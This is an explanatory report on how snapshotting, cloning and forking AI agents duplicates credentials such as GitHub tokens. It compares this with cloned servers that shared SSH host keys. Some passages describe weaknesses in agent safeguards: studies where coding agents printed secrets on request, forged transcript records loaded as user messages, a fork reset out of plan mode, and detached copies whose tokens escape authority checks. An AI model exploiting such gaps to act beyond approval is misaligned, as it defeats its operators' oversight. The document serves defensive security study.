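# Duplicated credentials when AI agents are snapshotted, cloned or forked

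## What happens to an agent's identity when the agent is copied?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using tools to run shell commands, edit files and send requests to outside services. Most of those services require a credential, such as a password, access token or private key, that proves identity or grants access. Operators can save a running agent and later start one or more copies of it. Each copy includes any credentials saved with the agent, so when two or more run at once, they present the same identity to outside services. Administrators of cloned servers faced this problem long before AI agents existed, but it is more pressing with agents because the software that runs them may copy them at every step of a task.

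Suppose a coding agent fixes bugs in a GitHub repository and holds a token that lets it push code. If its operator saves the agent's state and starts three copies to try different fixes, all three send requests to GitHub with the same token. According to GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise*, the log records a SHA-256 hash of the token (a fixed-length fingerprint), the type of authentication and the token's scopes, which are its permissions. The hash is the same for all three copies, so if one pushes bad code, the owner can't tell from the token data which copy did it.

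### Terms

Agent state is everything needed to continue an agent's work: the conversation so far, stored memory, files, running processes and open connections. DAPLab's *statefork give agents a rewind button* (2026), from Columbia University, has a longer list of machine state that includes databases, shell context, process memory, configurations, caches and tool state, several of which often hold tokens.

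A snapshot is a saved copy of some or all of an agent's state at one moment. Restoring a snapshot means starting to run again from it, whether or not the agent it was taken from is still running. A rollback returns one agent to an earlier snapshot and continues from there, so one agent is running before and after. A clone is a second machine started from the same disk image or snapshot as another. A fork is a second running agent that starts from another agent's state and then runs independently. The agent it came from is called the original.

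Products use "fork" for very different amounts of copying. In Anthropic's *Work with sessions*, a developer can continue, resume or fork a session, which is the conversation history. E2B sells sandboxes, which are isolated environments where an agent's commands run, and its *Fork sandbox* describes copying a running sandbox. The operation briefly pauses the sandbox, saves it with its full memory, resumes the original under its old ID and starts new sandboxes from the saved state. E2B says one call can request up to 100 forks.

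An identifier, such as a machine ID or a username, names something but proves nothing by itself, unlike a credential. Credentials differ in what the holder has to show. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on bearer tokens, defines them as tokens that any holder can use just as any other holder can, without proving that they hold a cryptographic key. GitHub's sample request sends its token as a bearer token.

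The alternative is a token tied to a key. *RFC 9449* (Fett, Campbell et al.) requires the sender to prove possession of the key as well as present the token. This helps against a thief who has only the token, but much less against forks. If the private key is in the files or memory that the operator copied, the fork has both the token and the key, so it passes the check as easily as the original.

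### Why operators copy agents

One reason to copy an agent is to try several approaches in parallel. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of a software agent that attempts several candidate fixes at once and keeps only the one that passes the tests. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists more systematic versions. In best-of-N sampling, N copies start from the same point and the best result is kept. In tree search, the agent repeatedly returns to earlier states and branches again. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the outcomes of its own attempts, needs tens to low hundreds of identical starting environments at every training step.

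Agents are also copied so that they can recover from errors. An agent that only writes text can backtrack by cutting off the end of its prompt, but this doesn't undo a coding agent's changes on disk, such as deleted files or installed packages. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that lets an agent or its user return to a saved state. In a Mario platform game, an agent that could retry from saved states scored 15 times as high as one that could not.

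Copying also avoids setup time. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) examines this at Amazon Web Services for short-lived cloud functions, which run in small virtual machines. Loading and initializing a customer's code frequently takes up to 60 seconds. Restoring a snapshot of a machine that has already done this can take as little as 4 milliseconds.

Copy-on-write makes this practical because each copy doesn't need its own full set of memory and files. In *TimeTravelContainer*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how their NVIDIA program uses it to fork a whole running container (a group of processes with its own view of files and network). At the fork, the system marks every page of the original's memory as read-only in hardware and lets the copies share it. When a copy first writes to a page, the processor raises a fault. The system then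 allocates a new 4 KiB page, copies the old contents into it and lets the write go ahead there. Pages that no copy writes to stay shared.

This saves a lot because an agent changes little at each step. In the tree searches that Dong and colleagues analysed, an average step changed 12.2% of process memory and about 0.005% of the files. A token loaded before the fork may well be in the unchanged memory, in which case the copies read it from the same bytes of physical memory.

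The TimeTravelContainer measurements, published in November 2026, come from chip-design software, which keeps gigabytes of mostly unchanging data in memory. The headline figure, cloning 84.1 times faster, is for one chip design, Ariane133, open in the commercial tool Cadence Innovus. Saving the session to disk, launching a second Innovus and loading the session took 86.5 seconds, while forking the running container took 1.03 seconds. On BlackParrot, a design with about six times as many cells, the times were 185.7 and 3.01 seconds, so forking was 61.8 times faster.

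The same tests produced the reported memory saving of 31 to 72 percent. The low end comes from two copies of Ariane133 after each had done some work, and the high end from six copies of BlackParrot immediately after the fork. The saving for those six copies fell to 34 percent as they worked. The reported range slightly overstates the saving, because the detailed results also include only 24 percent for two BlackParrot copies that had diverged. Guo, Zhang and colleagues replayed fixed sequences of tool commands without a language model, so the times cover copying the tool's environment but not waiting for the model.

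Forking an agent does not fork the outside services it uses. The three coding agents each have a private file system, but they share one GitHub. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that when their system discards a branch, it does not undo what the branch did over the network. Planarian can reverse some remote changes by sending opposite ones, such as restoring a deleted database row, but this works only for a single line of history. When a remote service cannot branch its own data, Guo, Chen and colleagues cut the fork off from Planarian's connection to that service so that the fork cannot interfere with the original.

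### Why a copy cannot tell which one it is

Every copy of an agent starts with the same state *s*, saved at the moment of copying. Any test that software inside the agent can run on that state is a function *f*, so *f*(*s*) has the same value in every copy. If the test returns "original", it does so in all three coding agents and is wrong in at least two. A longer test or a more capable model does not help. For the results to differ, each copy needs an input *x* that was not in the saved state, so that one computes *f*(*s*, *x*₁) and another *f*(*s*, *x*₂).

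Copies of an agent soon diverge because the language model's replies vary and clocks advance. Three copies of a coding agent, for example, will soon have written three different patches. Each copy can see its own patch but cannot infer from it whether it is the original or whether other copies exist. Fresh randomness from outside could usefully give each copy a unique name, but that would not settle which copy may keep using the old token. The token stays the same in every copy because nothing in the ordinary course of work rewrites it.

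Operating systems solved a small version of this problem long ago. On Unix-like systems, a process copies itself by calling `fork()`. The copy, called the child, is an exact duplicate apart from a short list of exceptions, and both processes continue from the same line of the program. The call returns 0 in the child and the child's process number in the parent, according to the Linux man-pages' *fork(2)* entry. The program uses this value to choose which path to take. The kernel, which is outside both processes, supplies the value. Wang and Zheng propose a similar call for agents, `branch()`, but have not yet implemented it. With three copies, it would return 0 to the parent and 1, 2 or 3 to the children.

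A process that calls `fork()` can use the return value to tell whether it is the parent or the child. Software inside a container or virtual machine usually isn't written to check whether it has been copied, since someone else makes the copy. TimeTravelContainer describes it as an advantage that a tool runs unmodified and "is unaware that its environment has been forked". That is useful for running old chip-design software, but it also means that nothing prompts software holding a credential to change its behaviour after the copy.

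Some hosts signal that a machine has been cloned or restored. Brooker and colleagues describe the generation identifier that Microsoft introduced with the 2012 version of its Hyper-V virtualization software. The host sets this 128-bit value, which changes when someone clones or restores the machine. Software inside the machine can compare it with the value it last read. Planarian provides a similar signal as text. After a rollback, the agent's conversation still describes files that no longer exist, so the runtime supplies a notice of the rollback and a description of the restored state to be added to the model's context.

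Brooker and colleagues liken cloning without a change of identity to an unintentional Sybil attack. The comparison is a little loose, because a Sybil attacker uses many identities, while clones share one. Both break the one-to-one match between participants and identities that most distributed protocols rely on.

They also discuss an operator who restores a machine from a snapshot when no other copy is running. They argue that, for practical purposes, this is the same machine as before, as long as the system can be sure that nobody will ever clone it. If the operator starts the same snapshot while the original is still running, the result is a second machine. The saved bytes are identical in both cases. Whether the operator has continued an agent or made another one depends on what else is running, which the snapshot doesn't record.

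### Moving an agent and multiplying it

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, try to define when two runs at different times count as the same agent. They define the lasting part of an agent as its identity record, its memory and its "body", which is the code, prompts and tools. They treat the model, the host machine and the chat channel as replaceable. They use this definition to distinguish seven operations that people tend to call simply "resume" or "fork".

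| Operation | What happens | Effect on continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | A process starts again in the same environment | The agent continues |
| Resume | A saved session or queued task reopens | The agent continues, if the same lasting parts load |
| Migrate | The model, its surrounding software, the host or the chat channel changes | The agent continues, after checks and authorization |
| Evolve | The body changes through its governed versions | Same lineage, new version of the body |
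| Identity update | The identity record changes under its own rules | Same lineage, new version of the identity |
| Replicate | The same saved state runs in several places at once | Shared lineage; a single authority only with coordination |
| Descend or fork | A separately governed agent begins | New identity and separate private state |

Zhao and Zhao use "fork" more narrowly than usual. Under their definitions, what E2B's or NVIDIA's engineers call forking is replication, and so is the case of the three coding agents. To count as descendants, the copies would each need a new identity and private state of their own, and in practice that includes new keys.

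A stable name is not enough to establish an agent's identity after the agent is copied. If someone copies an agent's directory to two servers, both servers hold the same identifier. Each copy can give the right name and the right memories, so these don't show which copy is entitled to continue as the agent. The two copies cannot both safely act as its sole continuation.

For migration, Zhao and Zhao's scheme keeps a record of the agent's authority in addition to its name. Before saving the agent, the old host stops accepting work and advances a counter called the authority epoch. The new host loads the saved state, passes its checks and takes a higher epoch before it resumes. Software that follows the scheme rejects work carrying an old epoch. In their supervised test series, all 14 exported installations refused to run again after the handover.

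Those installations were cooperating, though, and Slack, Telegram and GitHub do not check the epoch. Zhao and Zhao say their protection does not cover a detached copy with usable credentials of its own, and they did not test one. One of their section headings reads "Copying memory does not copy authority", which is reasonable as a rule about which copy should act, but copying memory that contains a bearer token also copies the access it grants. They acknowledge that stopping such a copy requires enforcement at the service itself, revocation of the credential, or an outside authority that the service consults.

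## Which secrets and identifiers does each kind of copy contain?

A fork can use only the credentials it can reach, and those depend on what the operator copied. A conversation fork copies the text that passed between the user, the model and the tools. A filesystem fork copies the disk and boots from it. A full-memory fork copies the disk and the machine's memory, so running programs continue from where they were.

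Sometimes a fork receives only a handle, a value that points to something elsewhere. For example, if an agent writes its notes to a remote memory store, the fork gets the store's address and password, and both agents then write to the same store. If the notes are in a local file instead, a filesystem fork gets its own copy, and the two copies diverge.

### Conversation transcripts

A transcript contains the user's prompts, the model's replies and every tool call with its result. Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent, saves it to a file in the user's home directory. According to Anthropic, forking a session creates a new session ID and copies the history, but does not copy the files the agent works on. Two forks in the same directory therefore edit the same files.

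Credentials get into transcripts by accident. Suppose the coding agent gets an authentication error from GitHub and prints its environment variables to check that the token is there. The output, including the token, goes into the transcript as a tool result, and any later fork of the conversation will contain it too. Anthropic warns that if a tool reads a `.env` file (where developers often put a project's passwords) or a command prints a credential, Claude Code writes the value to the session file. Claude Code doesn't encrypt that file.

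In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether anything stops an agent from printing a secret. They ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI with the same underlying model and asked each agent to read a secret from another program's environment. The agent printed the secret in all five runs with Codex CLI and in four out of five with Claude Code. With Gemini CLI, the model masked the value every time, but Gemini CLI itself did not enforce this. Because the researchers asked for the secret, the total of nine out of fifteen runs does not show how often agents leak one unprompted.

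Secrets are harder to remove from a transcript than from a disk. A secret on disk is usually in a named file, which a snapshot tool can skip. In a transcript, the secret is ordinary text, and the model may have repeated it in a reply or pasted it into a later command. Software can search for known formats, and Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Code redacts GitLab tokens with prefixes such as `glpat-` and `glrt-`. This kind of search can miss a database password that somebody made up, because it has no such prefix.

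Li and colleagues had each agent write a note and then deleted the note's file, but the text remained in the transcript. In all 15 runs, web pages that the agents fetched through the shell also remained there after the task.

TanStack, which publishes open-source JavaScript libraries, lets developers choose which workspace files go into a snapshot. According to TanStack's *Pick Which Files to Keep*, the checkpoint still stores the whole conversation, whichever files the developer chooses. If the agent has already printed a password from `.env`, excluding that file may not keep the password out of the checkpoint.

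Claude Code can compact a long conversation by replacing older messages with a summary. When it resumes the session, it loads the summary instead of those messages, according to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*. A token from early in the session may then be missing from the model's context, unless the summary repeats it.

Developers can also copy a session file to another host or mirror transcripts to shared storage, so that a different server can pick up the work. That server may have none of the original's files or logins, but if the transcript contains a working bearer token, the fork has the access that token grants. I would not assume that a conversation fork contains no secrets just because it copies the least.

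### Long-term memory

Many agents save notes for later sessions, typically project conventions and user preferences. These notes often include account names, and an agent may also save a password for reuse. Li and colleagues found that all three products loaded text an agent had written to a memory file into the model's input at the next session. Notes in the user-level file were loaded in every project, so a secret there reaches unrelated sessions as well as forks.

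Conversation forks on one machine normally share these files, so one fork could overwrite the other's notes. Li and colleagues replaced the model with a script and changed a file between the agent's read and its write. Only Claude Code's built-in write tool rejected the outdated write; the other tools overwrote the change. With a real model, the change survived in all 99 valid runs because the model reread the file or appended to it.

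A snapshot from Kiro Crew, an agent product, packs memory databases, scheduled jobs and configuration into one portable file, according to Kiro's *Snapshot & restore*. Kiro suggests using it to move to a new machine or to keep two instances in sync. Two synced instances have the same scheduled jobs, so both could post the same daily report.

When an agent's memory is in a remote store, both forks connect with the same password and write to the same memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, discusses shared memory as a separate problem because a fact that one agent writes may influence what another does. Teams that build shared memory on purpose can decide who may write what, but forking an agent turns its private store into a shared one without anyone making that decision.

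### Environment variables

Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to the programs it starts. Operators often store API keys and database passwords in them, as with the GitHub token in the running example. They also contain identifiers such as usernames and project names.

Li and colleagues report that the agent's tools, sub-agents and MCP servers inherit such a credential, and that other programs running under the same user account can read it. MCP servers are programs that connect an agent to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol.

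A conversation fork doesn't include environment variables, since they aren't part of the transcript. The new session inherits them from the process that starts it. If the fork runs on the same machine as the original, that process is probably the same shell with the same token, so the fork has the credential anyway.

A hosting platform may restore environment variables after a filesystem fork, even though they exist in process memory and not on disk. Snapshots of Box, Upstash's agent sandbox, contain the disk and some configuration. A restored box keeps the source box's environment variables. It does not keep an agent API key that the developer passed directly, and instead uses the key saved on the developer's account for that model provider.

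Excluding the key from the snapshot doesn't give each box a separate identity, because two boxes restored under one account will both use the account's saved key unless the developer sets another. Upstash also leaves out the network policy, which the developer has to pass again on restore. A developer who forgets could restore a box with the original's environment secrets but not its network restrictions.

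Programs can also write environment variables to disk. Vaughan (2026), in *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot*, a personal blog post from July, reports that Codex CLI saved snapshots of the shell environment with API keys in plain text. Codex removes variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names from the environment it passes to subprocesses, but this filter did not cover the snapshot files. Vaughan recommends tightening the file permissions until OpenAI fixes this. That keeps out other users of the machine, but an operator who copies the whole disk still copies the files.

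### Files in an image or on disk

Long-lived secrets are often stored in files. A developer's machine may have SSH private keys, cloud credentials, `.env` files and Git settings that contain a token, along with identifiers such as the machine ID and hostname. If somebody copied any of these into a container image during the build, every container started from that image has them too.

The agent's own login may be among these files. On macOS, Claude Code stores API keys and tokens in the Keychain, the system's password store, when it is available. On Linux, according to Anthropic, it uses a file that only the owner can read. Most sandboxes run Linux, so a filesystem fork will usually include the login if the developer signed in inside the sandbox. According to *Claude Code credential & settings files*, documentation for a small third-party project called scitex-agent-container, the file holds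 an access token and a refresh token, which is used to get new access tokens. That project runs several agents per host on a single login, so its agents share an identity even without a fork.

Credentials also turn up in files that people don't usually think of as secret. TechTalks' *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)* describes one such file, an agent's local settings. When a user approves a shell command, the agent can save it there to avoid asking again, along with any password the command contains. Scanners that look for secrets in source code often miss this file.

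TanStack's *What a Snapshot Stores* documents the most explicit filtering among these products. By default its portable snapshots skip these paths:

- `.git`, `node_modules` and anything whose name begins with `.env`, at every depth
- `CLAUDE.md` and `GEMINI.md` at the top of the workspace
- skill folders for Claude, Codex and Grok

Before it hashes or stores the content, the library also writes zero bytes over the values of secrets it has resolved. This removes known passwords from files that a list of paths would miss because their names don't suggest they hold secrets. It presumably misses a credential that the agent created during the task, since the library never resolved it.

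A developer who supplies a custom `exclude` rule has to copy the default policy first. Otherwise, the new rule replaces the default ones and `.env` goes into the snapshot. TanStack's *Portable Sandbox Snapshots* also warns developers not to accept a checkpoint ID or thread ID as proof of access. If a server treated one of these identifiers as a credential, anyone who learned it could open the saved files and conversation.

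E2B offers full snapshots, which are the default, and filesystem-only snapshots. According to E2B, a sandbox created from a filesystem-only snapshot reboots from disk and loses anything that existed only in memory. A password typed into a running program is therefore lost, but a token in a configuration file remains, and the program will read it again when it starts.

Snapshots can also outlast the agent. When a developer deletes an Upstash box, its snapshots stay in storage, along with the secrets they contain, and can be restored at any time.

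### Process memory

A program has to load a secret into memory to use it, so a full-memory fork includes decrypted private keys, cached access tokens and passwords that were never written to disk. It also includes the internal state of random number generators, so two copies may later generate the same keys.

AWS's *Working with snapshots* describes what a snapshot captures in Lambda MicroVMs, small virtual machines that start from a prepared image. AWS builds the image, lets the customer's application finish initializing and then takes the snapshot. The snapshot includes the memory of every process the application launched, including background processes, along with the disk, network connections and open file handles. Every machine started from that image version resumes from this state.

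AWS tells customers that unique IDs, secrets or entropy generated during the build will be the same in every machine started from it. If an application creates an encryption key as it initializes, a thousand machines can start with the same key. AWS recommends generating such values after a machine starts, and provides a start-up hook for resetting any that were generated earlier.

E2B lets a developer snapshot a sandbox in the middle of a task, when the agent may already have logged in to several services. One use E2B suggests is for a user to configure an environment interactively and let others start from that exact state. If the first user logged in to GitHub while configuring it, the others may start with that user's login.

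E2B's templates, which are prepared starting points for sandboxes, should contain fewer secrets left over from setup. During a template build, E2B restarts the operating system before capturing the long-running process, so programs used only for setup are no longer in memory. E2B describes this as a way to save memory and start faster, but it should also remove secrets that only the setup programs held, except any they wrote to disk.

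Logging out before a snapshot may not be enough to keep secrets out of it. Li and colleagues report that nothing in the three agent products wipes memory after use. In 15 runs, they searched files and running processes after tasks had ended and found no leftover data. They did not examine physical memory, which a full-memory snapshot saves, so their search doesn't show whether old secrets survive in such a snapshot.

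### Open connections

An open connection, such as one to GitHub, has state at both ends. The local state consists of addresses, counters and, if the connection is encrypted, session keys. A full-memory snapshot can copy all of this, but it cannot copy the state at GitHub, which is still set up for one client.

Products handle open connections differently. AWS captures them in the snapshot and tells developers to check them after a start and reconnect if necessary. Its own libraries usually do this automatically. E2B drops all active connections when it takes a snapshot, so clients must reconnect.

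After the connection drops, the program still has access because the token is in its memory, and it will normally use the token to open a new connection. To GitHub, three full-memory forks look like one client that has connected three more times.

### What a resumed agent reloads

Li and colleagues compared coding agents, which restore mainly text, with operating systems, which restore a suspended program with its full state. All three products they tested reloaded the saved transcript without checking that it was genuine. When the researchers added a forged record in the right format, each product loaded it as a message from the user in eight of eight runs. An attacker needs write access to the user's files to do this, but the forged instruction then reaches an agent that may still have working credentials.

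Scheduled tasks also persisted in Claude Code, although the test task didn't run within 200 seconds of its scheduled time. The permission mode, which determines what the agent may do without asking, did not carry over. Li and colleagues ran the agents non-interactively, which affects this result. According to Anthropic, resuming a specific session from a terminal usually restores its mode. A session that ran with all permission checks off instead restarts in the mode a new session would have.

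Forking can loosen a restriction. In plan mode, Claude has to present a plan for approval. A terminal session that ended in plan mode resumes in that mode, but if the developer adds the fork option, the copy starts in the same mode as a new session. Depending on the settings, the copy may then be able to edit files straight away.

Sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of its work, did not get this reset. In all 45 runs, they could write outside the workspace if and only if their parent could. These modes only control what the software on the developer's machine allows. GitHub accepts the token from any fork that sends it, whatever mode the fork is in.

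### Why copying tools have little to go on

Ding and colleagues found that research usually treats credentials as configuration to set once, rather than as state with a lifecycle. They found almost no work on retiring a token when the permission behind it lapses, or on recording which credential allowed which action. Of the 435 works they collected, 269 deal with retrieving stored state and only 27 offer any form of rollback. They describe their collection as a scoped map of the field, so these figures indicate what researchers study rather than what products can do.

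Their proposed alternative helps to explain the trouble with transcripts. They write an item of state as

*s* = ⟨*v*, *a*, *c*, *m*, *p*, *r*, *k*, *τ*⟩

Here *v* is the value, *a* is the authority that allows its use, and *c* is its scope, meaning which users, tools and periods it covers. The rest record whether it may change (*m*), where it came from (*p*), which actions it influenced (*r*), what type of item it is (*k*) and when it dates from (*τ*). Most memory systems explicitly store only *v*. A snapshot tool therefore copies a credential in a transcript like any other string, since there is no *k* to identify it as a credential and no *c* to limit it to the original agent.

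Designers have handled a little of this by hand, through product settings such as TanStack's exclusions and Upstash's treatment of API keys, but these settings work only for the places the designers thought of.

### Inventory for three forks of a coding agent

The table applies all this to the coding agent with three forks. In this example, the agent runs on Linux, receives its GitHub token as an environment variable and has printed the token once while debugging. The conversation forks run on the original's machine, in the same directory and under the same user account. The other forks run on new machines, and the operator has excluded no files. "Own copy" means each fork has a separate copy of the same value, and "shared" means all of them use the same thing.

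| Item | Conversation fork | Filesystem fork | Full-memory fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session ID | New for each fork | Same ID in each saved session | Same ID in each running session |
| GitHub token in the transcript | Own copy | Own copy, in the session file | Own copy |
| Local memory notes | Shared file | Own copy | Own copy |
| Remote memory store | Shared store | Own copy of the address and password; shared store | Own copy of the address and password; shared store |
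| GitHub token in the environment | Not in the fork, but usually available from the same shell | Absent, unless the platform restores it or a program saved it to disk | Own copy |
| `.env`, SSH keys and agent login files | Shared files | Own copy | Own copy |
| Machine ID | Shared machine | Same value on each disk | Same value on disk and in memory |
| Keys and random generator state held only in memory | Absent | Lost at reboot | Own copy |
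| Open connection to GitHub | Absent | Absent; programs log in again | Local half at most; programs reconnect with the same token |

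## What went wrong when cloned servers shared SSH host keys and machine IDs?

Administrators usually log in to remote servers over SSH (Secure Shell), an encrypted protocol for running commands on another machine. Each server proves its identity to users with a key pair called a host key. Since at least 2011, researchers and customers have repeatedly found cloned servers that still had the host key of the machine they were copied from.

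### What a host key proves

When a user connects, the server sends its public host key and proves that it holds the matching private key by signing data from that connection. The user's SSH program, called the client, must then decide whether the key belongs to the server the user wanted.

*Oh SSH-it, what's my fingerprint?* (2022) describes how the client does this. It looks up the server's name in a local file, `known_hosts`, with three possible results:

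- If the stored key matches, the connection goes ahead.
- If the file has no entry for that name, the client shows the key's fingerprint (a short hash) and asks the user whether to continue.
- If the file has a different key for that name, the client warns that the host's identification has changed and that someone may be intercepting the connection.

A careful user would check the fingerprint through another channel before accepting it. Bugiel, Nürnberger and colleagues note in *AmazonIA* (2011) that Amazon made this possible by showing a new server's fingerprint in its console output. But the output took a few minutes to appear, and they assumed most users didn't wait for it. Accepting the first key without checking is known as trust on first use. After that, the user's safety depends on nobody else having the private key.

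Suppose servers A and B come from one image and have the same SSH host key. Anyone with administrator access to A can read the private key and set up a machine that impersonates B. A client that connects to this machine gives no warning because the key matches the one it has stored for B.

The attacker also has to intercept B's traffic, for example by hijacking B's network address or controlling a router between B and the user. This makes a copied host key much less useful to a thief than the coding agent's GitHub token, which works from anywhere. Recorded traffic is fairly safe. SSH encrypts each session with a separate key that an attacker can't easily derive from the host key, as John Kristoff explains on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry.

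How the user logs in determines what an attacker on the network path can gain. If the user types a password, the attacker can pass it on to the real server and then read or change everything in the session. If the user logs in with a key, the attacker can still pretend to be the server. Bugiel and colleagues give the example of a script that uploads backups automatically and would send the attacker a copy.

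A client can also reach the wrong clone without any attack. According to an article on Habr, a self-publishing site for programmers, a deleted server's address may later go to another clone. The client would then connect to a different machine that has the key it already trusts.

### Host keys in public Amazon images

Amazon lets customers publish machine images, which are disk copies that anyone can use to start a server. Bugiel and colleagues scanned 1,225 of them in 2011. In a group of 1,100, about 29% contained a host key that new servers did not replace at first boot. Everyone who started a server from such an image got the same private key.

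Bugiel and colleagues then looked at running servers in Amazon's Tokyo region. Of the 2,533 that accepted SSH connections, 604 (nearly 24%) shared a host key with at least one other. The researchers traced 11 of the shared keys, used by 278 servers, to public images. An attacker could get the private key for any of these 278 servers by renting a machine started from the same image, which cost as little as three cents an hour. The researchers believed that the other shared keys came from private images, so an attacker would have to break into one of the clones to get the key.

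A duplicated host key also reveals which image a server came from, and an attacker can read the key without intercepting any traffic. Balduzzi, Zaddach and colleagues (2012), in *A Security Analysis of Amazon's Elastic Compute Cloud Service*, matched more than 2,100 running servers to their exact image this way. An attacker who knows the image can start a copy and search it for weaknesses.

Balduzzi and colleagues analysed 5,303 of the 9,650 images in Amazon's catalogue between November 2010 and May 2011. They found leftover login credentials in 21.8% of the images they analysed. In most of these, the only leftover was an SSH public key, which lets in only someone with the matching private key, normally the image's creator. Only 191 images (3.6%) had leftover passwords, which anyone could extract in hashed form and try to crack.

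They also found 56 private SSH keys for logging in to other machines, 54 of them without a passphrase, and 67 keys to Amazon accounts. Amazon contacted the affected customers. When it couldn't reach a customer quickly, it made the image private.

### Newer measurements of secrets in images

For Security Cafe's *AWS CloudQuarry* (2024), Eduard Agavriloae and Matei Josephs listed about 3.1 million public Amazon images and selected 26,778 to search. They left out commercial publishers and accounts with more than 50 public images, where they expected to find fewer working secrets. They found 121 working AWS access keys, about 20 of which gave full control of an account. Because they picked images whose owners were likely to be careless, the results can't be used to estimate the rate across all public images.

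The owners were slow to react. Agavriloae and Josephs wrote to more than 70 companies, and 90 days later only ten of the keys had stopped working. They then gave the list to AWS, which notified its customers, and two weeks after that 58 keys still worked.

The same researchers, Agavriloae and Josephs, later searched 8,437 public images on Google Cloud and found no secrets. In *GCP CloudQuarry*, they attribute this to Google's rule that only approved publishers may make an image public. They skipped images with paid licences, so they can't rule out secrets in those.

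Container images have the same problem. Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues examined 337,171 of them for *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (2023) and found secrets in 8.5%, including 52,107 private keys. They then scanned the internet and found 275,269 servers using just 740 of those keys, an average of about 370 servers per key. Some servers used the keys for SSH and others for TLS, the protocol that secures websites.

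Much higher figures usually come from counting everything a scanner flags. In *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026) ran a secret scanner on 52,895 widely used container images, and it flagged 76.9% of them. They checked a random sample of 1,100 detections by hand and judged only three to be plausible credentials, one of which was an SSH host key. Most of the other detections in the sample were package checksums and other operating-system data.

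A rate of three in 1,100 would still mean roughly 13,000 plausible credentials across all 4.9 million detections, although many could be copies of one another. Kapelinski and colleagues didn't test whether any of them worked. Their sample counts detections, not images, so I wouldn't compare this rate directly with the 8.5% figure.

### Which step failed each time

Giving a clone a new host key means deleting the copied key and generating another. Most Linux distributions generate host keys at boot only if they find none, so a clone keeps the copied key unless someone deletes it.

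The hosting company DigitalOcean normally removed SSH host keys when a customer created a server from a snapshot, but in July 2013 it announced that some Ubuntu-based systems might have kept them. It began removing the keys when servers created from snapshots first booted, but only where it was confident that the server would generate new ones.

The caution made sense. Sauthoff reports in *Ubuntu 14 doesn't generate ssh host keys during first boot* (2017) that a virtual machine started without host keys and didn't generate any, so SSH logins failed. DigitalOcean left customers to fix their existing servers. It advised them to replace the keys and make new snapshots, because any server started from an old snapshot could get the old key again.

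A server normally has several SSH host keys, one for each signature algorithm. According to an undated help page from the hosting company Unihost, an error introduced into installation software on 10 April 2015 stopped it from regenerating only one of these, the Ed25519 key. The error affected 14 standard images of CentOS, Debian, Ubuntu and openSUSE, and every server installed from one of them had the same Ed25519 key. An administrator who compared only the RSA keys of two servers would probably have seen nothing wrong.

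Ed25519 was fairly new to SSH at the time, and other tools also didn't fully support it yet. Frank, in *ssh host key ed25519 not generated*, reported that cloud-init, a program that configures many Linux cloud servers when they first start, didn't create missing Ed25519 keys. Unihost doesn't name cloud-init as the cause of the 2015 error.

Cloud-init's own settings caused the next failure. In May 2018, Khramov reported in *CVE-2018-10896 cloud-init* that servers cloned from a Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 image all had the same host keys. Cloud-init can detect that a machine is new, but Red Hat had configured it not to delete host keys. Red Hat relied on a separate service to generate them, and that service could not detect new machines, so it left the copied keys in place.

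Cloud-init's default configuration had the same setting. Moppert traced it to Fedora, a related Linux distribution, in *cloud.cfg.tmpl should not include "ssh_deletekeys: 0"*, and cloud-init's developers removed the line. Red Hat rated the problem as low severity and released its fix in September 2020, more than two years after Khramov's report. The setting may have survived so long because it does no harm on a server that nobody copies.

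The most recent case is LightNode, a hosting brand of the Chinese company Kaopu Cloud. In December 2025, Kristoff reported on APNIC's blog that 29,776 LightNode addresses with RSA host keys had only 478 different keys among them. More than 10,000 addresses had the key from LightNode's Ubuntu 22.04 template.

One server with many addresses could produce a similar pattern, but Kristoff also installed several systems himself and concluded that each template comes with its own fixed keys. He couldn't tell whether LightNode never runs the key generator or runs it with the same random input every time. In the second case, deleting a key and generating a new one would produce the same key again. LightNode did not reply to him.

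Kristoff considers an impersonation attack fairly unlikely, and none of these accounts reports one. The lack of reports is only weak evidence of safety, since the victim of a successful attack would have seen no warning.

### How a machine decides that it is new

Software that replaces host keys has to distinguish a new machine's first boot from an ordinary restart. The simplest test is whether the host key files are missing. Because each clone's disk includes any key files that were in the image, this test works only if somebody removes the keys before making the image or the hosting company removes them from each copy.

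Cloud-init relies on an instance ID that the cloud platform gives each machine from outside the disk. It saves this ID and, at the next boot, compares it with the one the platform now supplies. If they differ, cloud-init treats the machine as new and, if the deletion setting is on, replaces the host keys.

The comparison fails if the platform supplies the same ID to every clone. The Habr article describes preparing one Ubuntu virtual machine, booting it, shutting it down and making 100 full clones. The image still contained the instance's settings, so all 100 clones had the same instance ID, and cloud-init did not reliably repeat its first-boot work. The clones also shared one SSH host key and one WireGuard private key, so WireGuard, a VPN program, treated them as a single participant.

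Creators of public images can break the process more simply by leaving out cloud-init. Balduzzi and colleagues give this as a reason Amazon servers kept the keys that came with their image.

The opposite error is to replace the keys of an existing machine. In Launchpad's *cloud-init regenerating ssh-keys*, a user of the German hosting company Hetzner reports that host keys on Ubuntu machines occasionally changed after an ordinary reboot. The SSH client warned about the change, and the user accepted the new keys while noting that this was insecure. False alarms like these make people more likely to ignore a real warning.

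Cloud-init may replace the keys correctly but too late. Carrez found in *ssh is started before hostkey is installed/regenerated* that SSH on Ubuntu cloud images could start before the new keys were ready and briefly use the key built into the image. Anyone who connected then would store the shared key and get a warning at the next login.

A running SSH server can keep using the old host key from memory after the key file is replaced. Unihost tells customers to restart the SSH server or reboot the machine after replacing the file. This is a particular problem for full-memory forks of an agent, which never go through a first boot, so something else has to trigger re-keying.

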